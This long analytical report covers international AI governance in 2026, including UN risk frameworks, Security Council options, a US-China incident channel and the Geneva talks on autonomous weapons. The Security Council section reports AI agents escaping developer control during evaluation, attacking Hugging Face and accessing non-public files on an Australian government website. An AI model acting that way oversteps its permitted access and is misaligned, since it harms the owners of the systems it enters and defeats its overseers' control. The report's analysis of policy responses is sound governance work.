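The UN vehicle rules affect carmakers through market access, and the same approach could work for AI companies. For example, the EU could bar a company from selling any AI model until it had opened its most capable one to independent evaluators. A company that kept its newest model for internal use would still have to comply to keep selling its older ones. Ordinary product rules wouldn't cover the internal model, because they apply only to models on sale.

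The EU would first need a law, because officials cannot refuse a company for not following a principle. The officials would need a list of approved evaluators, a minimum level of access and a deadline. The company's home government might retaliate with tariffs. The company could also leave, and European hospitals and businesses would then lose a tool that their competitors elsewhere still had. A large market can take that risk more easily than a small one, so Macron's idea has a chance if the EU adopts it, but very little chance if 18 governments have to act separately. He does not seem to have formally proposed it yet.

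### The Bridgetown summit and the risk framework

Guterres made his own proposal on 23 November in Bridgetown, Barbados, at an AI safety summit that the UN and the Barbadian government co-hosted. The summit excluded military uses of AI. Ministers from Norway and Finland were due to attend, along with a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts.

He called for a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" with six elements, as allAfrica reports:

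- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards and standards
- basic requirements for transparency
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support so that every country can put these into practice

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told reporters before the summit that the framework was for countries to use in building up their own arrangements for AI safety. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", he said. According to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), Guterres gave a similar reason in his opening speech, saying that he did not want to assume one model fits every country and hoped instead for comparable assessments and common terms.

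Suppose a hospital in Kenya wants to use an American AI model to answer patients' questions in Swahili. A laboratory in Singapore has tested the model in English and rated its medical risk as moderate. Kenya's regulator can use that result only if it knows how the laboratory tested the model and what "moderate" means. With shared terms and methods, the regulator could rely on the English results and spend its own money on tests in Swahili, which the American developer may never have done. Kenya would still decide whether the hospital could use the model.

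At the Global Dialogue in July, Costa Rica's delegate proposed that states first agree, before the 2027 meeting, on terminology, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation and compatible incident reports, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. They would accept one another's tests and certificates later. Officials and engineers could do much of this work without settling whether AI needs a treaty.

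There are other reasons to avoid a treaty, which the sponsors have less cause to emphasise. Guterres wants the framework within a year, but the cybercrime convention took five years just to negotiate. The United States had told the General Assembly in September that it rejected global control of AI. Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*, an English version of an AFP report, describes international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. A voluntary text gives both countries fewer obligations to object to.

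Independent oversight of advanced models fits this approach least well. A country can adopt common terms on its own, but it cannot examine a foreign company's unreleased model unless the company agrees or its home government requires it. If the framework is not regulation, the companies that most need oversight can refuse it. Guterres could answer that many of them have just promised access in the Paris Call. The framework could then specify what that access should include, and other governments could at least see which companies had refused it.

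UNECE's arrangement for products with embedded AI is a discouraging precedent. Like the proposed framework, it was voluntary and flexible, and it attracted few signatures, if any, in its first year. Frontier AI gets far more political attention than product standards. Gill counted 135 leaders who mentioned AI at the General Assembly in September 2026, up from three in 2017. This attention should help get the framework written, but the officials who would have to apply it may be no more interested than the agencies that ignored UNECE's text.

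The timetable is not entirely clear. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that, at the closing press conference, Guterres called on governments to "begin discussions" but also urged them to develop the framework within a year. Governments could claim to have met the first request by starting talks in 2027, even if those talks produced no framework.

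The summit did not adopt the framework, and its organisers had not planned a negotiated result. It ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the call as a political appeal by the hosts with no firm financial commitments, and reports finding no evidence of promises from Washington or Beijing.

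### What a small country can do

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, was more interested in what happens when something goes wrong. allAfrica reports that an interviewer asked her whether the developer of an AI agent that breaks into a Barbadian bank should have to pay, and whether Barbados needs a "kill switch" to block the developer's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, and wanted the right to stop using a model to be a condition of buying it.

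A kill switch in a sales contract would help if the government's own AI system started giving out false information or deleting records. It would not stop an agent that attacked the bank from another country, because Barbados would have no contract covering that agent. For the bank, the duty to pay is more useful, and it depends on the rules for cross-border damage that governments promised in the Paris Call to clarify. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, also has little bargaining power with an AI company. Caribbean governments would have a better chance of getting such terms if they bought AI services together.

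Many countries could not respond to a serious incident even if they had a switch. Gill, citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. These teams help organisations stop an attack and repair the damage. The World Bank puts about 25 countries in the low-income group, so at least three quarters of them must have no team. The comparison leaves out middle-income countries and does not measure how good the teams are. The Bank also classes Barbados as high-income, so some high-income governments are still short of experts.

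Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to narrow the gap. The hosts' declaration sets a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges but lists no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung. If the fund divided that sum equally among the 134 developing countries in the Group of 77, each would receive about $22 million. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 for an H100 chip, each country could buy about 700 chips, with nothing left for electricity, buildings or staff. The participants' proposal that countries share regional pools of chips therefore makes sense.

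But for safety work, a country needs trained people more than chips, both to test AI products and to respond to incidents. A small team can test many products through the developer's ordinary online service. "Capacity" covers both building AI and checking it, and a government that has to choose may well prefer a data centre it can show to voters. Donors who care about safety could reserve part of the money for testing and incident response teams.

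Some of the cooperation has started without the fund. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that by July more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI skills. By the summit, the network had 27 centres in five regions. China's participation is a good sign for practical cooperation, although joining a training network does not commit it to anything on frontier models.

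### A new Secretary-General

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, about eleven months before his deadline for the framework. He said in Bridgetown that he would advise his successor to make control of AI a priority, but no successor had been appointed by early December.

The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council, where each permanent member can veto a candidate. The Council held its tenth informal vote on 30 November. Business Standard gives the results for the four best-known candidates of the eight:

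| Candidate | Background | In favour | Against | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | Head of UNCTAD | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | Diplomat | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett (Guyana) | Ambassador to the UN | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | Head of the IAEA | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Some of these candidates have experience relevant to AI. Grossi runs the agency that Støre wants to imitate, and the UN's product-safety principles came from Grynspan's organisation. Nusseibeh's country signed the Nordic appeal. None of this shows what they would do in office. The Associated Press lists AI among the subjects that divide the five permanent members, so candidates have little reason to promise a strong position on it before the vote.

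The UN Charter has no rule for what happens if the office of Secretary-General falls vacant, according to inSüdthüringen's *Hängepartie um Guterres-Nachfolge*. The Security Council could recommend someone for a short term, or the UN could have an acting Secretary-General. Guterres has ruled out staying on. UA.News' *The UN Security Council Has Not Agreed on a Successor to Guterres* (2026) reports that the American ambassador has already raised the possibility of an interim leader. If the Council does not agree in December, the choice passes in January to a Council with five new elected members.

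An acting Secretary-General would probably keep existing programmes going and avoid new quarrels with powerful governments. That would hurt the framework more than most UN work, because it is based on one man's speeches and no resolution supports it. The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue are safer, since the General Assembly created them and only it can end them. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists other projects that Guterres announced in July and that his successor will inherit, including a pledge on child safety and an initiative on AI's environmental effects. A new leader with limited money and staff could easily let some of them lapse.

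The Nordic appeal depends less on who becomes the next UN Secretary-General. Its sponsors are governments, which can submit a draft resolution to the General Assembly themselves, and Støre and Stubb remain in office when Guterres leaves.

By early December 2026, no government appeared to have submitted a draft resolution on either the framework or the institution, and no donor had publicly committed money to the fund. The day after the summit, an Assembly committee split 79 to 57 over Russia's text on the UN's role in AI, so a sponsor would have to work hard to reach consensus. The next good opportunity is the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, where Barbados, Finland or Norway could ask states to agree on Costa Rica's list of shared terms and incident reports. That would leave about six months to write the rest of the framework before Guterres's deadline.

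## The Security Council and frontier AI

The institution Finland and Norway want and the framework Guterres wants would cover only governments that chose to take part. The Security Council is the only UN body that could impose duties on every member state without waiting for ratifications. It has discussed AI several times but has imposed no duties. The two countries with most of the leading developers can each veto its decisions.

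### From the first AI meeting to the 2026 briefing

The United Kingdom called the Council's first formal meeting on AI, held in July 2023, and speakers raised a wide range of concerns. The UN press account *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* records that Guterres spoke of a possible "defining moment" for hate speech and disinformation. According to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*, China said AI should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. Russia questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI at all.

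Members then held informal meetings, including one on disinformation in December 2023, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*. The United States convened a second formal meeting in December 2024. Much of that meeting dealt with war, and Guterres warned about algorithms that select targets, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. According to the United Nations, a briefer at a debate in September 2025 listed loss of human control among several risks.

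France held the Council's rotating presidency in September 2026 and called a ministerial briefing on frontier AI for the 23rd. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an article from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told reporters that the summer's incidents had prompted the meeting, according to ABC Color's *El Consejo de Seguridad debatirá hoy las amenazas de la IA* (2026). In those incidents, developers lost control of AI agents, which then entered outside computer systems without permission. OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. On the day of the briefing, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in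 June and accessed non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and alleges that it was one of more than 80 incidents caused by testing without adequate safeguards, according to ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026), a news digest from an Australian think tank. This is one side's claim, and it doesn't show how serious the other incidents were.

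These events gave the Council a much better reason to meet than it had in 2023, when speakers mostly discussed harms that might occur. The Australian case also crossed a border. But the known incidents involved no violence, and no government seems to have ordered them. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings* wondered whether interacting algorithms could one day trigger a war. Nothing that happened in the summer came close. A more plausible danger is that a government discovers an unknown agent in its military network and mistakes it for a deliberate attack by the country where the developer is based.

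According to the Center on International Cooperation, France also argued that the Council should be involved because AI makes it easier to obtain expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses, including in biology and chemistry, and the Council already deals with the spread of biological and chemical weapons.

### What the developers asked for

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Council that companies should not build AI systems without strong evidence that they can keep them aligned, monitored and safe. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and for a fast, accurate system for reporting incidents. He also wanted secure channels for governments, experts and critical infrastructure operators to warn one another about new weaknesses. Reuters' *AI chiefs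 warn UN Security Council of security risks* quotes him saying that "labs in San Francisco alone" cannot make the most important decisions.

OpenAI had failed Altman's test two months earlier, when it could not keep its agents inside an evaluation. This failure shows why someone other than the company should judge the evidence, though it does not make the test wrong. Xinhua mentions no proposal from Altman for who the judge should be.

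Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, spoke by video. He named misuse and loss of control as the two main risks and said that both were serious enough for the Security Council. He made three proposals:

- narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
- systems that let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments
- global standards for testing models, with a system for notifying governments of incidents that matter to global security

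The first would be the easiest to agree on and would change the least, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its members to make biological weapons by any method. The convention does not require states to make AI developers check whether their models would help a terrorist. Adding that requirement would bring negotiators back to Amodei's harder proposals on testing and verification.

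Amodei also said that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make its releases safe, but that managing the risks was "ultimately bigger than any one company", according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not, so Anthropic has both commercial and safety reasons to want common rules.

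Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted companies to be required to share full agent traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent did. He argued that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", in which a few companies and countries have much better systems than everyone else. His company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American models restricted such work more tightly. Delangue has an interest in openness, since Hugging Face's business is built on sharing models, but his example still counts against the view that restricting access always makes people safer.

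Yoshua Bengio, the Scientific Panel's co-chair, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. He also called for the licensing of frontier AI, which the Panel's own reports may not do (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

All four speakers supported some form of incident reporting, but for different audiences. Amodei's system would notify governments of the most serious cases, while Delangue's would give outsiders a detailed record. A full trace of an attack helps defenders learn from it, but could also teach attackers how to repeat it. States would have to decide who can see which details before they could ask companies to report incidents.

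### How governments answered

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. He wanted bodies like the Council to share good practice so that countries could build their own expertise. He also said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation.

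Neither position rules out reporting incidents. A government could warn another about a runaway agent without accepting a global regulator, and countries would probably need such warnings to cooperate in an emergency. Russia was more guarded. Its deputy representative said each state should decide its own controls and that any dialogue should be between governments and work by consensus. Barrot wanted states to write common rules within the UN. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments had to ensure that AI companies were transparent and prepare better for accidents.

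Latvia returned to the subject on 24 November with an open debate on technology and conflict resolution, chaired by its president, Edgars Rinkēvičs. Frederick Humphries, a vice-president of Microsoft, told the meeting that attackers can now turn a newly found software flaw into a working attack in less than 24 hours, according to IANS's *India warns against terrorists deploying emerging technologies*. This leaves governments less time to check what happened or explain their intentions, which makes it harder to keep a crisis from escalating.

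The figure comes from Microsoft's annual report, and Microsoft sells security software. It also describes what is possible, not how long attackers usually take. Even so, it suggests that an incident report arriving after a week would mainly help people learn from the incident. India's representative, P. Harish, was more concerned about terrorists misusing the technology, a worry that also motivated the Council's most ambitious piece of law-making on weapons.

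### From a statement to a binding decision

Suppose another OpenAI agent enters an Australian government network, and Australia asks the Council to act. Australia has no seat on the Council in 2026, but any UN member may bring a situation to its attention. The Council would have four main options:

| Step | Agreement needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential statement | All 15 members | Records a common view |
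| Resolution urging states to report incidents | Nine votes and no veto | Recommends that states report |
| Finding of a threat to the peace | Nine votes and no veto | Creates no duty alone, but opens the way to sanctions |
| Resolution with duties for all states | Nine votes and no veto | Binds all 193 UN members |

**A presidential statement** is a text that the Council's president reads out after all fifteen members have agreed on it. The members don't vote on it, so the veto doesn't apply, but any one of them can block it by refusing to agree. At the end of 2025, four members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a statement on AI in their own names, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. This suggests that all fifteen could not agree on a text, or that nobody expected them to.

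A short statement on incidents still looks possible. It could express concern about AI agents that enter systems without permission and encourage states to share information. The United States could accept that as good practice, especially if the text did not name an American company. Australia would get some sympathy, and the next country to suffer an incident would have an agreed text to cite.

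**A resolution urging notification** would need more detail. It might ask a state to warn another within 24 hours of learning that an AI system developed on its territory had entered the other's networks. The drafters would first need the common definition that Bengio asked for. Counting every automated probe of a website would produce more reports than officials could handle, but counting only incidents that caused serious damage might exclude Australia's case.

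The United States could veto this resolution or abstain, and in the Council's practice a permanent member's abstention does not block a decision. An American government might abstain if it disliked the text but did not want to defend secrecy about runaway agents. If the resolution passed, American companies could still ignore it unless American law required them to report. The General Assembly could make the same recommendation with no risk of a veto. The Council would mainly add political weight, particularly if the United States and China both voted in favour.

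**A finding of a threat to the peace** is more serious because the Charter makes it a condition for sanctions. Such findings aren't limited to wars. In September 2014 the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, and used the finding to call for aid, not to punish anyone. A finding on AI could likewise cover loss of control in general without blaming a country.

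The Covid-19 pandemic is a less encouraging precedent. The Council did not adopt its first resolution on it until July 2020, largely because the United States and China disagreed over any mention of the World Health Organization. With AI, they would be arguing about their own companies. Each would also worry that a general finding could later support sanctions against it, although it could veto those too. An agent that shut down hospitals in several countries might justify the finding, but one intrusion into a government website hardly would. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* notes that the Council has done little to work out how AI relates to this part of the Charter.

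**Binding duties** would be the Council's strongest step and are the least likely. Latvia's ambassador said before the November debate that the Council did not intend to set global rules for AI and that this was the Assembly's job, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. But the Assembly can only recommend rules, whereas the Council has imposed legal obligations on all countries before.

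### Resolution 1540 as a model

On 28 April 2004, the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1540 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. This was seven months after US President George W. Bush asked the UN for such a measure, far less time than the cybercrime convention took.

The resolution gives every state three main duties. States may not help non-state actors get these weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire or use them. They must also control the materials by keeping account of them, guarding them and checking exports. The Council left the details of the laws to each government and set up a committee of its members to follow progress.

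India and Pakistan objected that the fifteen members of the Security Council should not legislate for all the other states, which had no vote on the text. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, voted for it anyway.

The record of compliance is mixed. The Council asked every state to report to the committee within six months, but after two years only 129 of the UN's 191 members had done so. By 2022, 185 of 193 had sent at least one report, but North Korea never had. The reports are governments' own accounts of their laws, and the committee's 2016 review still found gaps, for example in how states secured biological materials. The committee can arrange help for a government that lacks the necessary laws or staff, but it cannot punish one that does nothing. Still, many countries passed laws that they would otherwise probably have adopted later or not at all, which is a considerable achievement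 for a text negotiated in months.

An AI version could require every state to make developers secure their tests, protect their models from theft and report any agent that enters an outside system. A small state with no developers could comply by passing a short law. Most of the work would fall on the United States and China, and also on France, home to Mistral AI, and the United Kingdom, home to Google DeepMind.

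The main difference from 2004 is that an AI resolution would regulate successful companies that the permanent members' governments want to support. Resolution 1540 required little of them, because they already had controls on weapons materials and wanted other countries to do the same. None of them wanted terrorists to have a nuclear bomb. After what Kratsios told the Council, an American veto of an AI resolution seems almost certain. *Aware but Unwired* finds that the permanent members do not even agree enough to create a dedicated AI body, so a committee like the one on resolution 1540 is also unlikely.

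The permanent members might find it easier to restrict other countries. They could order all states to deny chips to an AI project in a country without a veto, while exempting their own projects. That could stop a reckless newcomer, but many governments would see it as a way to protect the leaders' advantage, and it would do nothing about the companies behind the 2026 incidents.

A narrower resolution on biological weapons has better prospects. Resolution 1540 already requires states to outlaw helping terrorists to make these weapons, whatever tools the helper uses. It probably doesn't cover a developer that didn't know its model was giving such help. The Council could fill this gap by requiring states to make developers test their models for this danger and block dangerous answers. Leading companies already do some of this, and the permanent members have as much reason to fear a biological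 attack as anyone else. The United States could still object to a UN duty on American companies, but that would be harder to defend here than on AI in general. The resolution would do almost nothing to reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China can warn each other about AI incidents without the Council. Their governments had discussed a notification system before President Trump received President Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, the day after the Council's briefing. According to Reuters, the system would cover AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. On 25 September, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

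This channel suits the danger Humphries described better than a Council resolution would. If an American company's agent got into a Chinese power grid, Washington could tell Beijing within minutes that the intrusion was an accident and explain what it was doing to stop it. It would not have to wait for the Council's fifteen members to meet and vote. China would still have to decide whether to believe the message, so the two sides should agree in advance what evidence to include.

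Other countries get little from the arrangement. It does not oblige the United States to warn Australia about an American agent, and the attack on Hugging Face, an American company, might not have met the threshold for telling China. Notification also depends on the government learning of the incident in time. If a developer takes a week to tell the US government, China will wait at least that long. A law requiring companies to report incidents quickly to their own government would improve both this channel and any UN system.

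Earlier crisis lines between the United States and China have not always worked. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel may be easier to keep open if engineers and civilian officials run it, but either government could still stop answering during a wider dispute.

By early December 2026, there was no public evidence that the channel was operating. Neither government appears to have announced a notification, named the offices that would send and receive one, or published a threshold for using the channel. The first follow-up exchange was due by November, and Trump was to meet Xi again that month at the APEC forum in Shenzhen, but neither side seems to have reported progress on the channel since. They may have used it in secret, as governments often do with such channels.

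## The talks on autonomous weapons

The United States and China could set up an AI incident channel on their own, but a rule on autonomous weapons in Geneva needs the agreement of all 128 states in the talks. The talks began in 2014 and are the longest UN negotiation on a product that uses AI. In November 2026 about 100 governments wanted to start work on a treaty, but a few military powers blocked it.

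### A convention that works by consensus

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm civilians and soldiers indiscriminately. Most of its rules are in separate protocols, including ones on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one formal objection can stop a new protocol.

Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, states that the CCW has produced no new law on weapons for 30 years. This is nearly right, because the parties last adopted restrictions on weapons themselves in 1995 and 1996, although they also adopted a protocol in 2003 on clearing up explosives after a war.

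A party can choose which protocols to accept. Russia could therefore let the others adopt a protocol on autonomous weapons without joining it, much as a government can stay out of a UN vehicle regulation. Russia still has reasons to block one. A widely supported protocol could help create customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as law, and which can bind a state that never signed a treaty. Turkey was worried about this in September 2026. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, its delegate said for the record that agreeing to the experts' text did not mean accepting its contents as customary law.

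### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a person approving the strike. As Anews explains, the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. A drone whose pilot chooses each target is not autonomous in this sense. A weapon can be autonomous without AI if a simple sensor triggers the attack.

States took until 2026 to agree on a working description of autonomous weapons. The chair of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained on the last day that the description depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its maker designed it for. A drone that can attack only a particular column of tanks that an officer has picked out would presumably fall outside the description. A drone that can search a valley and attack anything it identifies as a tank would fall inside,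 even if its maker sold it mainly for reconnaissance.

### From informal meetings to a draft

The parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group is open to all parties and also works by consensus.

Support for new rules grew, but the talks produced little. In 2018, 26 countries backed a complete ban, but Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia opposed formal negotiations, according to campaigners quoted in Mercado Militar's *Potencias bloquean conversaciones formales sobre los "robots asesinos"*. Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu* reports that 68 states wanted a legal instrument by the 2021 Review Conference. That conference sent the subject back to the experts.

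In 2023 the parties gave the group a three-year mandate to write "elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be. An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could both accept the phrase. The group met formally for 30 days and finished late on 4 September 2026.

The group's text describes autonomous weapons, confirms that the laws of war apply to them and calls for control and human judgement in their use. It states that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. To reach agreement, the group removed much of what the majority wanted. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting a week later, records the complaints. Brazil regretted the loss of passages on whether a weapon is reliable and predictable and whether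 people can trace its decisions. Ireland regretted the loss of a requirement to review the legality of modified weapons. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

Turkey accepted the text only on the understanding that "must" referred to duties a state already had. It also rejected any reading that would require states to share source code or training data. So even the strongest wording in the draft may create no new obligations. The agreed description is still useful, because negotiators cannot ban or restrict a weapon until they have defined it.

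### The Review Conference of November 2026

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted 66 parties ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. During the week it counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty.

The conference opened on Monday 16 November and stopped before noon. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, join the debate, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. Russia's representative promised "full, positive and constructive support" the same day. The parties adopt their agenda by consensus too, so Russia could hold up the meeting without arguing against a treaty.

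For much of the week, states talked informally behind closed doors. On Thursday the Russian delegation repeatedly asked for changes to the draft report, including changes to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. The United States suggested that negotiations should take five years. France sought support for a mixture of binding and non-binding rules.

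By Friday night the delegates had a draft that would have launched negotiations on a "framework protocol". The protocol would mainly have set out how the existing laws of war apply to these weapons, with further rules where appropriate. HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, a version of an AFP report, describes delegates crowding around Russia's representative shortly before midnight. One diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was still actively opposing negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "nobody's innocent" and thought others were behind Russia.

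He had some grounds for this. A Reuters report carried by Khaama Press names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules on a short timetable. The Guardian's account, relayed in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, adds Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey to the countries that preferred a non-binding text. That list oversimplifies at least France's position, since France had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate. But a government with doubts about a treaty could stay fairly quiet while Russia took the blame.

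The conference ended shortly before five on Saturday morning. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The parties therefore agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. The experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding. Disputes over procedure also kept the conference from reviewing how states apply the existing protocols, which was one of its main tasks.

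### Achievement or delay

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, agreed. The change is real, because the old mandate covered only the elements of an instrument and the new one covers the instrument itself. The new mandate does not call this work negotiation, but that probably matters little in the meeting room, because delegates have to negotiate to draft a common text.

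Campaigners thought the states had only given themselves more time. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that the states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had wanted binding rules within a year, called the outcome a missed opportunity.

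Armies are already using AI in weapons while the experts talk. According to Mother Jones, many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine use AI to steer themselves over the last 500 metres to a target. A person may still have chosen that target, so such a drone isn't necessarily autonomous in the sense used in the talks, but a software change could allow it to select targets without a person. The longer states wait, the more of these weapons they will own and the more they would have to give up under a ban.

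The campaigners have the better argument, because Russia and the United States gave up almost nothing in November. They can still object to any sentence in the instrument, and in 2028 they can object to making it binding. A treaty remains possible, as Nakamitsu says, but it was already possible before the conference.

### Ways round a blocking state

Supporters of a treaty could take it to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5 for negotiations on autonomous weapons, with 9 abstentions. The votes in favour were more than twice the 79 that were enough to start the cybercrime convention. Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the abstainers.

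The Assembly has previously adopted a weapons treaty that was blocked under a consensus rule. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets conditions for exporting conventional weapons, at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. China joined in 2020, but Russia never signed, and the United States signed without ratifying.

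There seem to be enough votes for a similar move on autonomous weapons, but many of the governments that cast them would rather stay with the CCW. South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate, but warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere and dividing states further. Singapore argued that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out. This reluctance benefits the blocking states, which can keep refusing as long as the others return to the CCW.

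Willing states could also negotiate outside the UN. After the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines in 1996 but did not ban the mines, Canada invited other governments to write a ban, and they adopted one in September 1997. In February 2007, Norway started a similar process on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and it produced a treaty in 15 months. Governments that did not want a ban could stay away, and no government that took part could hold up the others.

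Campaigners have wanted the same for autonomous weapons for years. According to HotNews' *ONU a ratat șansa unui tratat privind "roboții ucigași"*, one campaigner expected New Zealand or Austria to start talks outside the UN after the failure in 2021. Five years later, both countries were still making proposals inside the CCW.

### What treaties without the great powers achieved

About 160 states belong to the landmine treaty and about 110 to the cluster munitions treaty. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and about 30 countries have finished clearing their land of mines. Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and other abandoned explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013. By the end of 2023, members of the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed all the stocks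 they had declared.

The treaties also influenced some countries that stayed out. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines after the Gulf War of 1991 and became the largest donor to mine clearance. The last American maker of cluster munitions stopped production in 2016. It is hard to tell how much of this the treaties caused, because armies also had military reasons to give up weapons that endangered their own troops. But public disgust probably made these weapons harder to keep.

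War has since weakened both treaties. Russia has used mines and cluster munitions heavily in Ukraine, and the United States sent both weapons to Ukraine. Casualties from mines and abandoned explosives have risen again. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they were leaving the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, and Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty. Such bans seem to hold best among states that don't expect to need the weapon soon.

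A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than a ban on mines. Inspectors can count mines and watch a government destroy them, but two drones that look identical may differ only in their software, and an army could install the autonomous version on the day a war begins. A treaty among willing states could still limit what their own armies buy and discourage their companies from supplying others. It would do little to restrain Russia, the country several of those states fear most.

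### How much applies to civilian AI

States could negotiate on civilian AI under a voting rule, as they did on cybercrime, so that one delegation could not stop work over the list of observers. Outvoted governments would still not have to join the treaty. The consensus rule explains why there is no treaty on autonomous weapons, but Russia would probably reject one even if other states adopted it by vote.

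Secrecy should be less of an obstacle with civilian AI. A company can let outside experts test a model, as several developers promised in Paris, while an army is unlikely to show a rival how its drones pick targets. But the source code and training data that Turkey refused to share are also what AI companies guard most closely. Negotiators also can't always separate civilian AI from military AI. Mother Jones reports that the Pentagon has used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, in the war against Iran. A limit on training the most capable models, such as the one MIRI proposes, would therefore affect armed forces too, and their governments would probably resist it for much the same reasons as in Geneva.

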